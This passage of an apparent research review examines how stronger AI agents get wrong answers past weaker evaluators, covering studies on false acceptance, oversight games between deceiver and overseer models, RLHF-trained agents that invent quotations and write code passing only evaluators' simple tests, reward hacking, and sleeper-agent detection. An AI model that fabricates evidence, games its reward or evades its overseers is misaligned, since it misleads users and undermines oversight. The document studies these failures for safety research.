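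None of these agents was asked to mislead the evaluator. They were told to solve the problem and got it wrong. So *f* can rise by 51 percentage points between a weak agent and a strong one with no attempt at manipulation, and comparing *f* across agents of different ability is weak evidence of how much they manipulate. However, all 15 models had been through post-training, and if some of that training rewarded solutions for looking right, it may have shaped a few of these errors.

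### The share of approval from wrong answers

If *f* rises from 32% to 83% and the agent's accuracy rises from 50% to about 72%, the odds formula gives the same share of approval from wrong answers, ignoring the small rise in *t*.

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of approved solutions, which gives the share of approvals that went to wrong answers. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. Among the solutions that GPT-4o approved, the difference was only 2.5 points. The larger model still got a smaller share of its approvals from wrong answers, but its lead had shrunk by about three quarters. Over the full sets of problems, filtering by an evaluator typically closed 30% to 50% of the accuracy gap between a weaker agent and a stronger one.

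On the same tasks, the stronger agent usually had a higher false acceptance rate but a smaller share of wrong answers among its approved ones. The first two rows of the invented example at the start show the same pattern, which could reverse if people gave the stronger agent harder work. Approval did become less informative in the experiment as agents got stronger. For the strongest agents, approved solutions were at most about 10 percentage points more accurate than unfiltered ones.

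### When a stronger evaluator helps

More capable evaluators did better on average, since the models that solved more problems themselves were also better at judging other models' solutions. But the benefit depended on how hard the problem was. Zhou and colleagues scored evaluators by averaging the rate at which they accepted correct solutions and the rate at which they rejected wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, the score rose steadily with the evaluator's ability. On hard maths problems, which the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, the score levelled off at about 65%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, it barely rose.

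This is probably because these evaluators tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on a hard problem their own answer is often wrong. On the harder maths problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A somewhat more able evaluator that still fails most hard problems has few additional correct answers to compare with. It can even do worse than guessing, as happened on the hard language problems. For instance, an evaluator that makes the same mistake as the agent will approve the wrong answer and reject the right one.

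This also reduces the reward for honest success. As problems got harder, evaluators rejected more correct solutions but did not reject more wrong ones. An agent therefore gains less approval for solving a hard problem than an easy one, even though the hard one takes more work.

When the agents were strong, using a much better evaluator made little difference. GPT-4o filtered out only slightly more of the agents' mistakes than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, because both missed most of them.

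Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Larger evaluators were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false acceptance rate did not fall reliably, and in some model families it rose. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose an evaluator. They propose measuring how much more accurate the agent's approved answers are than its answers overall. In a test on 144 pairs of models, this measure predicted fairly well how much an agent improved when it kept trying until the evaluator approved.

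Evaluators helped most with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where checking an answer can take less work than finding it. They helped least with questions of fact, because an evaluator that doesn't know a fact has no quick way to check it.

An evaluator's lead over the agent does not reliably predict how well it detects the agent's errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested two scores that use a second model to flag a first model's likely errors. When the second model was 57 percentage points more accurate than the first, one score ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 84% of the time, compared with 60% when the two models were almost equally accurate. But the other score did slightly better with the almost equal pair (75%) than with the unequal one (70%).

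Newer and larger evaluators also seem to reach a limit. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had five agents plan sequences of software calls and six evaluators, ranging from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4, grade the plans. On vaguely worded requests with no reference solution, the evaluators' size hardly affected how well their grades matched those of an exact scoring program. For plans written by GPT-5.4, agreement ranged only from 78% to 81%. Combining all six evaluators did no better than using the best one, which suggests they made much the same mistakes.

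This result is less direct evidence about false acceptance than it may appear. Verma and colleagues made the requests harder by making them vaguer, and a more able evaluator can't recover information that a request leaves out. They also made full marks the default in their instructions, and a lenient evaluator matches the scoring program whenever the agent is right. When the default was half marks, agreement with the program improved by 5.6 points for the weakest agent but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest.

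Changing what the evaluator has to do may help more than making it larger. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract individual facts from the record of an agent's actions and a logic program to combine them. For example, a user might want a hotel booking to start on the day their flight arrives, but the agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a room from 15 March. A program comparing the two dates will catch the mismatch, which a model reading the whole record may miss. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter evaluator was over 90% accurate at detecting when agents ten times its size had invented results instead of admitting failure. The method also ignores the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the verdict. However, it requires stating the requirements as checkable facts, and the researchers measured accuracy against the majority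 verdict of three leading models, not a known truth.

### Evaluators that share the agent's mistakes

Differences in ability may not explain all of the fall from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. If models are more likely to overlook mistakes made by models from the same developer, that accounts for some of the fall.

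Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Models that were better at solving problems accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from models in other families, but more from themselves and from their own family.

One possible reason is that strong models already check their work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those by Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. An agent that checks its work removes the mistakes its checks can find, so an evaluator that checks in the same way will tend to miss the ones that remain. This resembles the earlier example of an agent that picks the one wrong draft its evaluator will pass, except that here the agent is trying to get the answer right.

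In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each evaluator was and how convincing each agent's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the evaluator had written it. All six models are small, so the experiment isolates the effect of the agent and evaluator being the same model but does not test a large capability gap.

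*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of three models answering questions from supplied documents, found no such effect. Models caught errors in their own answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two models caught them, a difference well within the margin of error. The two findings may be compatible, because researchers induced the errors in the document study, while the errors in the medical study were the models' own. A model has no particular reason to repeat an error that someone else planted, but when Jin and colleagues hid the model's own wrong answer and asked it to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

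Evaluators from nearly every model family missed more of the stronger agents' mistakes, so the trend in Zhou and colleagues' grid cannot be due only to agents and evaluators sharing a family. But a shared family does make 83% a poor estimate of what an equally able evaluator from a different family would accept.

### Agents asked to plant errors or win arguments

Greater ability might help an agent more once it sets out to write a wrong answer that will pass. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) contains a small test of this, in which seven models had to tell correct answers from flawed ones. GPT-4o wrote flawed answers to 200 questions, and then the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flawed answers to the same questions. All seven evaluators did worse against Claude's versions, by about 18 percentage points on average.

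GPT-4o had screened both sets and rated them about equally subtle. Its ratings evidently did not reflect what made Claude's errors harder to detect, which would be a problem for anyone relying on a weaker model to identify when a stronger model's errors have become subtler. But with only two writers, the difference in detectability might come from style or from how closely each followed instructions rather than from general ability.

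*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) varied both the advocate and the evaluator on questions with no agreed right answer. Four models wrote arguments for each side of 15 court cases in which the appeal judges had disagreed, and 20 models or settings of models decided between the arguments. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it should have won half the time if only the merits of the cases mattered. The stronger advocate in each pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the evaluator. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 90% of the time.

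More able evaluators were much harder for a lone advocate to persuade. Suttle and Lillis had each evaluator decide the cases without arguments, then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in about one case in ten, and Qwen3-8B in more than seven in ten. With two advocates, however, some of the smallest evaluators seemed hard to persuade, apparently because they could not tell good arguments from bad ones. One version of GPT-5 nano reversed its decision in 58% of cases when the two sides swapped places.

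How an argument is presented can matter as much as the evaluator's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. These results don't give a false acceptance rate, because changing a decision is not a mistake in a case that divided the appeal judges.

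### Oversight as a contest between rated players

The grids above show that the gap matters, but they don't provide a curve for estimating the effect of a given gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to fit one. They treat oversight as a game between a deceiver and an overseer that tries to stop it. Each model played both roles against the others and received a separate Elo rating in each role. The Elo formula from the debate trials then gives the deceiver's chance of winning, where *d* is now the deceiver's rating minus the overseer's.

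These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. They then linked the two kinds of rating with a line in three pieces. Let *g* be a model's general rating and *E*(*g*) its rating in one role of the game. Then

- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* is at most *g*₁
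- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* is at least *g*₂

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements in general ability don't raise its skill at the game. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above *g*₂, skill stays constant because the model has nothing left to learn about the game.

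One test of this used a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then leave the total between 17 and 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe totals. Weak models wrote programs that played badly and better models wrote better ones, but once a model had found the winning strategy, further ability gave no advantage. The ratings roughly followed the three-part line.

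The slope α determines how much of a lead in general ability carries over to the game. Suppose the deceiver and overseer start out equal, both in general ability and at the game, and only the deceiver improves. With a slope of 1, a 200-point lead in general ability gives the deceiver a 200-point lead at the game, and it wins 76% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, even a 400-point lead in general ability gives it only an 80-point lead at the game.

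| Deceiver's lead in general ability | Deceiver's success, slope 1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 57% | 53% |
| 200 | 76% | 64% | 56% |
| 400 | 91% | 76% | 61% |

The deceiver's chance of success also depends on how much the game favours one side when both are equally able. If it favours the overseer by 200 points, an equally able deceiver has a 24% chance of success and, with a slope of 1, needs a general lead of 200 points to reach 50%.

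If the overseer also improves, the result depends on both slopes. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the deceiver's is 0.5, a 200-point gain in general ability for both puts the overseer 100 points ahead at the game and lowers the deceiver's success from 50% to 36%. Oversight can therefore get easier as models improve, if the overseer's general ability grows as fast as the deceiver's.

None of these success rates is a gain from manipulation, because the deceiver in these games has no honest alternative to compare with.

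### Slopes in Mafia and Debate

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates another player each night. By day, the surviving players discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out. Engels and colleagues had one model play the Mafia member against five villagers, who acted as the overseers. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster, so in this game ability improved detection more than deception. A fixed group of villagers would still lose more often as the Mafia player's ability increased, because that player's rating also rose with ability.

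In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers and the judge was the overseer. The judges' ratings rose with general ability, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat on the main set of questions. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' result, since equal gains by opposing debaters cancel out. This result is encouraging for debate, but it is little evidence about an agent that argues alone. On one of the other three sets of questions, even the judges' ratings changed little with ability.

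Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how likely a chain of overseers would be to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step must succeed. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It was 10.0% for the game involving hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for the simulated escape.

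These figures are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the lines stay straight beyond the measured range, with no point at which ability stops helping. The estimates are too pessimistic if the deceiver's skill levels off first, and too optimistic if the overseer's does.

The samples were small, too. Each debate set had only 20 questions, and Mafia always had five villagers and one deceiver. A slope fitted to about a dozen models can change noticeably if one or two of them play unusually well. The measure of general ability adds uncertainty because Chatbot Arena ratings reflect voters' approval. A model that pleased voters without being more capable would get a higher rating, and Engels and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why some models did not fit the line.

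The models are also old by now. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and their highest-rated player was a version of GPT-4o. The models they rated could follow the rules of Mafia but often played clumsily, and the ratings don't show where performance in either role levels off for the models of late 2026.

The deceivers were role-playing, since they had instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not train the many models whose developers keep the parameters private. An agent trained on an evaluator's approval gets no instruction to deceive, but it can adapt to that evaluator over thousands of attempts. The deceivers in these games worked from a description of the rules and could not learn a particular opponent's habits from one game to the next.

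## Feedback training and people's acceptance of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues trained small agents on rewards that stood in for human verdicts, without telling them to mislead anyone. They then had people judge the agents' answers from before and after the training. People approved wrong answers much more often when the answers came from the trained agents. A later critique found that one of the two training tasks was nearly impossible to do honestly. This changes what the result means, but the result still has some value.

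### Two tasks and three stand-ins for a human verdict

In the reading task, the agent answers a question about a story or article of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests (about 34 per problem).

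All the agents had about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained the reading agent, a version of Llama 2, to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments. They trained the programming agent, a version of DeepSeek-Coder, to imitate correct programs. In every comparison, these agents are the baseline before feedback training.

The training reward was an automatic prediction of human verdicts, and it took three forms. Two were reward models, each used to train a different reading agent. One was task-specific, fitted to verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other was general, fitted to 38,716 comparisons of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena.

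Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming agent for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts less strongly (0.49), so an agent seeking approval would do better to aim for the easy tests than for a correct program.

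The human evaluators were more careful than most. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could see the full passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. These counts exclude people the researchers dropped in a trial round for being careless, cheating or agreeing with everything.

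Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so unlike the participants in the political trials, they had a reason to look for errors. But few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Evaluators on the reading task could check a quotation or skim for a name, but otherwise had to rely on the agent's argument.

### What people approved after the training

Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted any rating above 50% as approval. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the agent had answered it.

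| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The evaluators' error rate covers all verdicts, including rejections of right answers. For reading, the error rate was high even before the training, considering that tossing a coin would give the wrong verdict 50% of the time.

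The false acceptance rates were measured on questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each experiment. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points either way, which is wide but smaller than any of the three increases.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the agent was trained. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

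Wen and colleagues also trained agents directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training rewarded agents for choosing the right answer but not for arguing well, so people often found the argument unconvincing and chose "unsure". A developer who measured only approval would have preferred the agents that misled people.

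### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading agent invented evidence before the approval training and did so more skilfully afterwards. One question was why a doctor examined an alien named Parks without becoming suspicious. Both versions of the agent chose the wrong answer, that Parks had a very good disguise, and both invented a quotation from the doctor. The earlier version's quotation ended in nonsense. In the later version's quotation, the doctor patted Parks on the back and pronounced him healthy, and the evaluator wrote that the evidence directly supported the answer.

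The agent also argued more consistently after training. It usually defended one answer throughout, whereas before it sometimes started with one and ended up defending the other, which made people doubt both. Its logical errors became harder to spot. In one case, it started from the fact that authors can pay to make an article free to read and reasoned in orderly steps to a false conclusion about how the journal works. The evaluator found the logic reasonable but noticed that the argument never defined its main terms.

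In programming, the trained agent's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those it wrote before training typically failed the first test. Like the program with the nested loops, the trained agent's programs also tended to have fewer helper functions and more branching paths, so people were left relying on tests, which the agent had learned to pass.

Evaluators often began by looking for lines that might crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained agent wrote fewer such lines, which is an improvement in itself but also removed a clue that had helped people notice wrong programs.

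Some of the increase in false acceptance may therefore come from programs that were better, though still wrong. In one problem, a driver has winter tyres that last a fixed number of days. The trained agent's program counted the freezing days and divided, ignoring how they were spaced. It passed all three of the evaluator's tests and 44.7% of the benchmark's, up from 34.2% for the earlier program. In another case, the trained agent's program also passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the benchmark's, down from 58.1%. Wen and colleagues count each program as either right or wrong, so their false acceptance rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

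Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed code from their programming agent's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. They adapted it from a method that researchers at Anthropic had used to identify, almost perfectly, flawed code from "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write such code when they encounter a trigger. The method may have failed on the programming agent because a sleeper agent's internal activity differs when the trigger is present, while an agent that simply cannot solve a problem may have no internal signal that its answer is wrong.

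### Where the extra approval went

The rates reported by Wen and colleagues are enough to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Let *a* be the approval rate, *c* the proportion of outputs that are correct and *e* the evaluators' error rate. Adding *a* and *e* counts each approved wrong answer twice, because it is both an approval and an error. It counts each correct answer once, as an approval if people accept it and as an error if they reject it. Approved wrong answers therefore make up this proportion of all outputs:

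(*a* + *e* − *c*) / 2.

In the reading experiment with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, people's error rate in judging answers rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. Approved wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3 points, which accounts for almost the whole gain in approval. In programming, approved wrong answers rose by about 14 points if correctness stayed the same, which would account for the whole gain. In the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by nearly 11 points while approval rose by only 6, so people must have approved about 5 points fewer right answers.

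This counts against the innocent possibility that training simply made people readier to accept every answer, right or wrong.

Estimating the share of approval that came from wrong answers before and after training requires more assumptions. The reading agent was right about 52% of the time before training, and the programming agent about 35%. One assumption is that correctness fell to about 50% with the general reward model and did not change in the other two experiments. Another is that, before training, people accepted all wrong answers at the same rate as the ones Wen and colleagues used to measure false acceptance.

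| Experiment | Wrong answers among all outputs | Share of approval from wrong answers, before | Share of approval from wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 48% | 41% | 56% |
| Reading, general reward model | 48% → 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 65% | 46% | 59% |

These figures are rough. The second assumption matters because questions that both versions of the agent get wrong may be unusually hard to check, but it affects the estimates only through the initial approval rate. If that rate were 10 points higher or lower, the shares would change by less than 3 points.

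In programming, evaluators' approval was initially a useful sign of quality, since 65% of all outputs were wrong but only 46% of approved ones were. After training, 59% of approved programs were wrong, so approval had become a much weaker sign. On the reading task, approval had almost stopped indicating quality with the general reward model. With the task-specific model, approved answers were wrong more often than answers overall, though the sample is too small to put much weight on that.

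The agent was already inventing quotations before the approval training, so the rise of 6 to 14 points in approval is only what the training added. An honest agent might have started with lower approval, so none of these figures measures the gain from manipulation.

### A reading task with most of the text missing

Wen and colleagues published their study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. In 2026, the conference's blog post track published a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The three had planned to build on the study. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and roughly the original setup, the training reward again rose while accuracy slipped.

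But they noticed that their trained agents gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original imitator that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The cause seemed to be the code, which cut each passage off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages and check whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86% to 88% of cases, it did not. An agent that correctly answered every question that could still be answered and guessed on the rest would be right only about 57% of the time, unless something in the wording gave the answer away.

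The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the agent's argument, but none of the passage, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. An agent could therefore learn a good deal about sounding correct while learning very little about how to answer correctly.

If the agents in the original experiment also stuck to one letter, they were arguing for a letter that happened to be right half the time and hardly choosing answers. That is almost exactly the single-advocate arrangement in the debate trials, where people and models also did worse as the advocate became more persuasive. On this reading, the experiment is good evidence that optimizing arguments makes them more convincing whichever side they defend, but weaker evidence that an agent will give up a right answer for a persuasive wrong one.

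### What happened with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the agent and the reward model. Llama 2 could not read passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the agent reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model clearer scoring instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose along with it.

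This large improvement suggests that the agent sought approval honestly once that was possible. The improvement would probably have reduced the share of approval from wrong answers even if the agent had also become more misleading. Suppose people accept 65% of right answers, roughly what the earlier estimates imply for this reward model, and their false acceptance rate rises from 47% to 70%, as before. If accuracy also rises from 49% to 72%, the share of approval from wrong answers falls from 43% to 30%.

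Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the rerun does not show whether people accepted wrong answers more often. The agent still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more or less convincing. They also did not retrain an agent with the task-specific reward model, though they note that this model had no access to the passage either. They had a small academic budget, and a single run took eight high-end processors about three days.

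Chandna and colleagues also repeated the training with the new agent and prompts but again withheld most of the text. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole reason it appeared in the original setup, and the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. The researchers take this result as a sign that the effect is fragile.

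That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which is training reward going up while accuracy goes down. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about 2 points, from a level already close to chance, which is a small difference to base a conclusion on. An agent that keeps guessing while its arguments become more convincing would not be reward hacking by their definition, but it would be doing what worried Wen and colleagues. Only human evaluators could show whether the agent in this run was doing that.

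### Whether the flaws were the point

Wen and his co-authors replied in an earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said they had deliberately used flawed supervision to find out what an agent learns from evaluators who cannot check everything. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long article. They also said they had not prompted the agent to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving anyone. On the shortened passages, they said that common training software cuts text this way and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents.

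The reply is persuasive on the reward model. Evaluators often lack information that the agent has, and an experiment on weak evaluators has to weaken them somehow. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier debate trials had help, such as verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned withholding the passage. Both points are fair, but many real evaluators have no tool for verifying quotations either.

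The evidence is much less persuasive about the agent. The usual worry is about an agent that is better informed than its evaluator, but cutting the agent's text left it less informed. People in the human study could look through the whole passage, while the agent had trained on about a tenth of each one. Training software may often cut text, but a developer who found that the agent could answer only one question in eight would normally fix the problem.

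The two sides also disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was "unintended", as Wen and colleagues called it. They based much of their claim to novelty on that word, but Chandna and colleagues think it doesn't fit because the setup pushed the agent so hard towards misleading people. For the question of how much approval an agent can win through manipulation, the researchers' intentions matter less than whether the same incentives arise elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues accept that these incentives can arise elsewhere, and point to production systems trained on users' feedback.

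### What the programming result adds

The critique applies less strongly to the programming experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the code shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. The reward came from running the program, so it had some connection to correctness. The agent could also solve about 35% of the problems from the start, so it could earn approval honestly on some of them.

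The tangled code does have a plausible alternative explanation. The agent's output was limited to 384 tokens, and an agent that risks being cut off has a reason to write densely. Dropping helper functions may have been a way to save space that also happened to confuse human readers. But a length limit doesn't easily explain why the wrong programs passed the tests that people wrote. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming agent, and in the forum version they said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect.

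Another weakness is that Wen and colleagues modelled the reward on their evaluators' habits. The evaluators wrote a few simple tests and the reward came from similar tests, so it is not very surprising that the trained agent became good at passing them. The result still matters, because a reward model fitted to those evaluators' verdicts would probably have learned much the same rule. However, the size of the increase depends on how closely the reward matches the evaluators' habits, and a developer whose evaluators write harder tests could see a smaller increase.

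### Manipulation when honest success is out of reach

The dispute fits the earlier argument that an agent has the most to gain from manipulation when it cannot solve a task and the evaluator cannot check the answer. Both conditions held for most questions in the original reading experiment. The task also didn't let the agent say that it could not tell, so its best honest option was to guess and offer a weak argument. Accuracy rose by 23 points once neither condition held.

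This is suggestive, but in the reruns Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both the agent and the reward model, and later withheld it from both, so the effects of each one's access cannot be separated. The case in between, where the agent has the whole passage and the evaluator does not, matters most for a capability gap. The agent might still learn to be right, if right answers are easier to support with convincing quotations. Or it might ignore the passage and invent whatever sounds best, since the evaluator could not tell the difference.

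The study by Wen and colleagues also doesn't measure the effect of a widening gap. The agents had the same number of parameters before and after training, and hardly improved at their tasks. The evaluators came from the same pool throughout, and Wen and colleagues list not testing evaluators of different ability as a limitation. The study varied the amount of training on approval, but only between none and a full run. It therefore shows that false acceptance can rise by 18 to 24 points with almost no increase in the agent's ability at the task.

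More ability could push that number either way, and finding out which requires training agents of several sizes against the same evaluator.

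## Training runs that vary the size of the agent and the evaluator

Few researchers have trained agents of several sizes against the same evaluator. Those who did usually replaced the human evaluator with a model or a formula, which makes it easy to vary both the agent and the evaluator. But in the language-model experiments, "true quality" is often a better model's judgment, which can also be wrong.

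### Curves for measured and true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. As they optimized an agent against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

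They tracked the amount of optimization with KL divergence, which is zero if the agent's output probabilities have not changed and grows as the agent favours outputs it would once have rarely produced. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. If the agent writes *n* drafts and submits the one with the highest measured reward, its gain in true reward is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

With reinforcement learning, the gain is

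*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In both formulas, α determines how fast true reward rises at first, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. The KL divergence from choosing the best of *n* drafts is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, picking the best of 148 drafts gives *d* = 2 and the maximum gain, which is 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives *d* = 3 and a gain of 0.75. The maximum gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles it.

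Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain it. If measured reward is true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed fraction of any measured gain is real, however hard the agent optimizes. That fraction is 75% when the variance of the noise is a third of the variance in true reward. Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak in true reward.

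The size of the agent mattered much less than the size of the evaluator. Gao and colleagues compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against a reward model with 12 million parameters and against one with 3 billion. The larger agent started with better answers and gained less from training. True reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both agents, and the gap between measured and true reward was almost the same. Because the larger agent's true reward rose less, a gap of the same size would be a larger share of what training added to its score.

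Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of agent, and they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for agents that can.

### Sudden shifts in simulated tasks

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agent's neural network grew, and in four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular size.

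In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The goal is short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to keep their car stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway kept moving quickly, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the car on the ramp never moved.

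The sudden change resembles the threshold that Wang and Huang conjectured for manipulation. But stopping on the ramp, like teaching to the test, misleads no one, because the average speed really is high.

How often true reward fell varied with the kind of flaw in the reward. It fell in only one of the four cases where the reward included the right aims but gave them the wrong weights, and in three of four where the reward substituted a different aim, as in the traffic example. The remaining reward measured traffic speed on only part of the road, and true reward fell in that case too. In one harmless case, the reward encouraged the Atari agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

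Measured and true reward were strongly correlated across an agent's attempts in most cases, including several where true reward fell. A developer who checked this correlation would therefore have had little warning that true reward was falling.

### Why the two results differ

Gao and colleagues tested only two agent sizes, a factor of five apart, so they could easily have missed a sharp change. Pan and colleagues increased the agent's size by factors of 100 to 10,000. Gao and colleagues' smaller agent was also already a fluent language model, so it could write most of the answers that the larger one could. Pan and colleagues' small traffic networks had to learn to drive from scratch, and some strategies may have been beyond them.

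The flaws also differed. A learned reward model makes many scattered errors, and both of Gao and colleagues' agents could gradually move towards them. The flawed traffic reward had a single large loophole, and exploiting it required a completely different way of driving, so an agent could not move towards it gradually.

Size is only one measure of capability, and other measures can give different results for the same task. Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the Atari game, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training, true reward first rose and then fell.

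### Three sizes of agent against one evaluator

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a direct test with newer models. They trained agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a list of criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each answer met, and its verdicts determined the reward. For comparison, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the same answers.

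Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini all three stronger models rejected. For every size of agent, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The largest agent had more than four times as many parameters as the smallest but did not get a noticeably larger share of its new credit from wrong verdicts.

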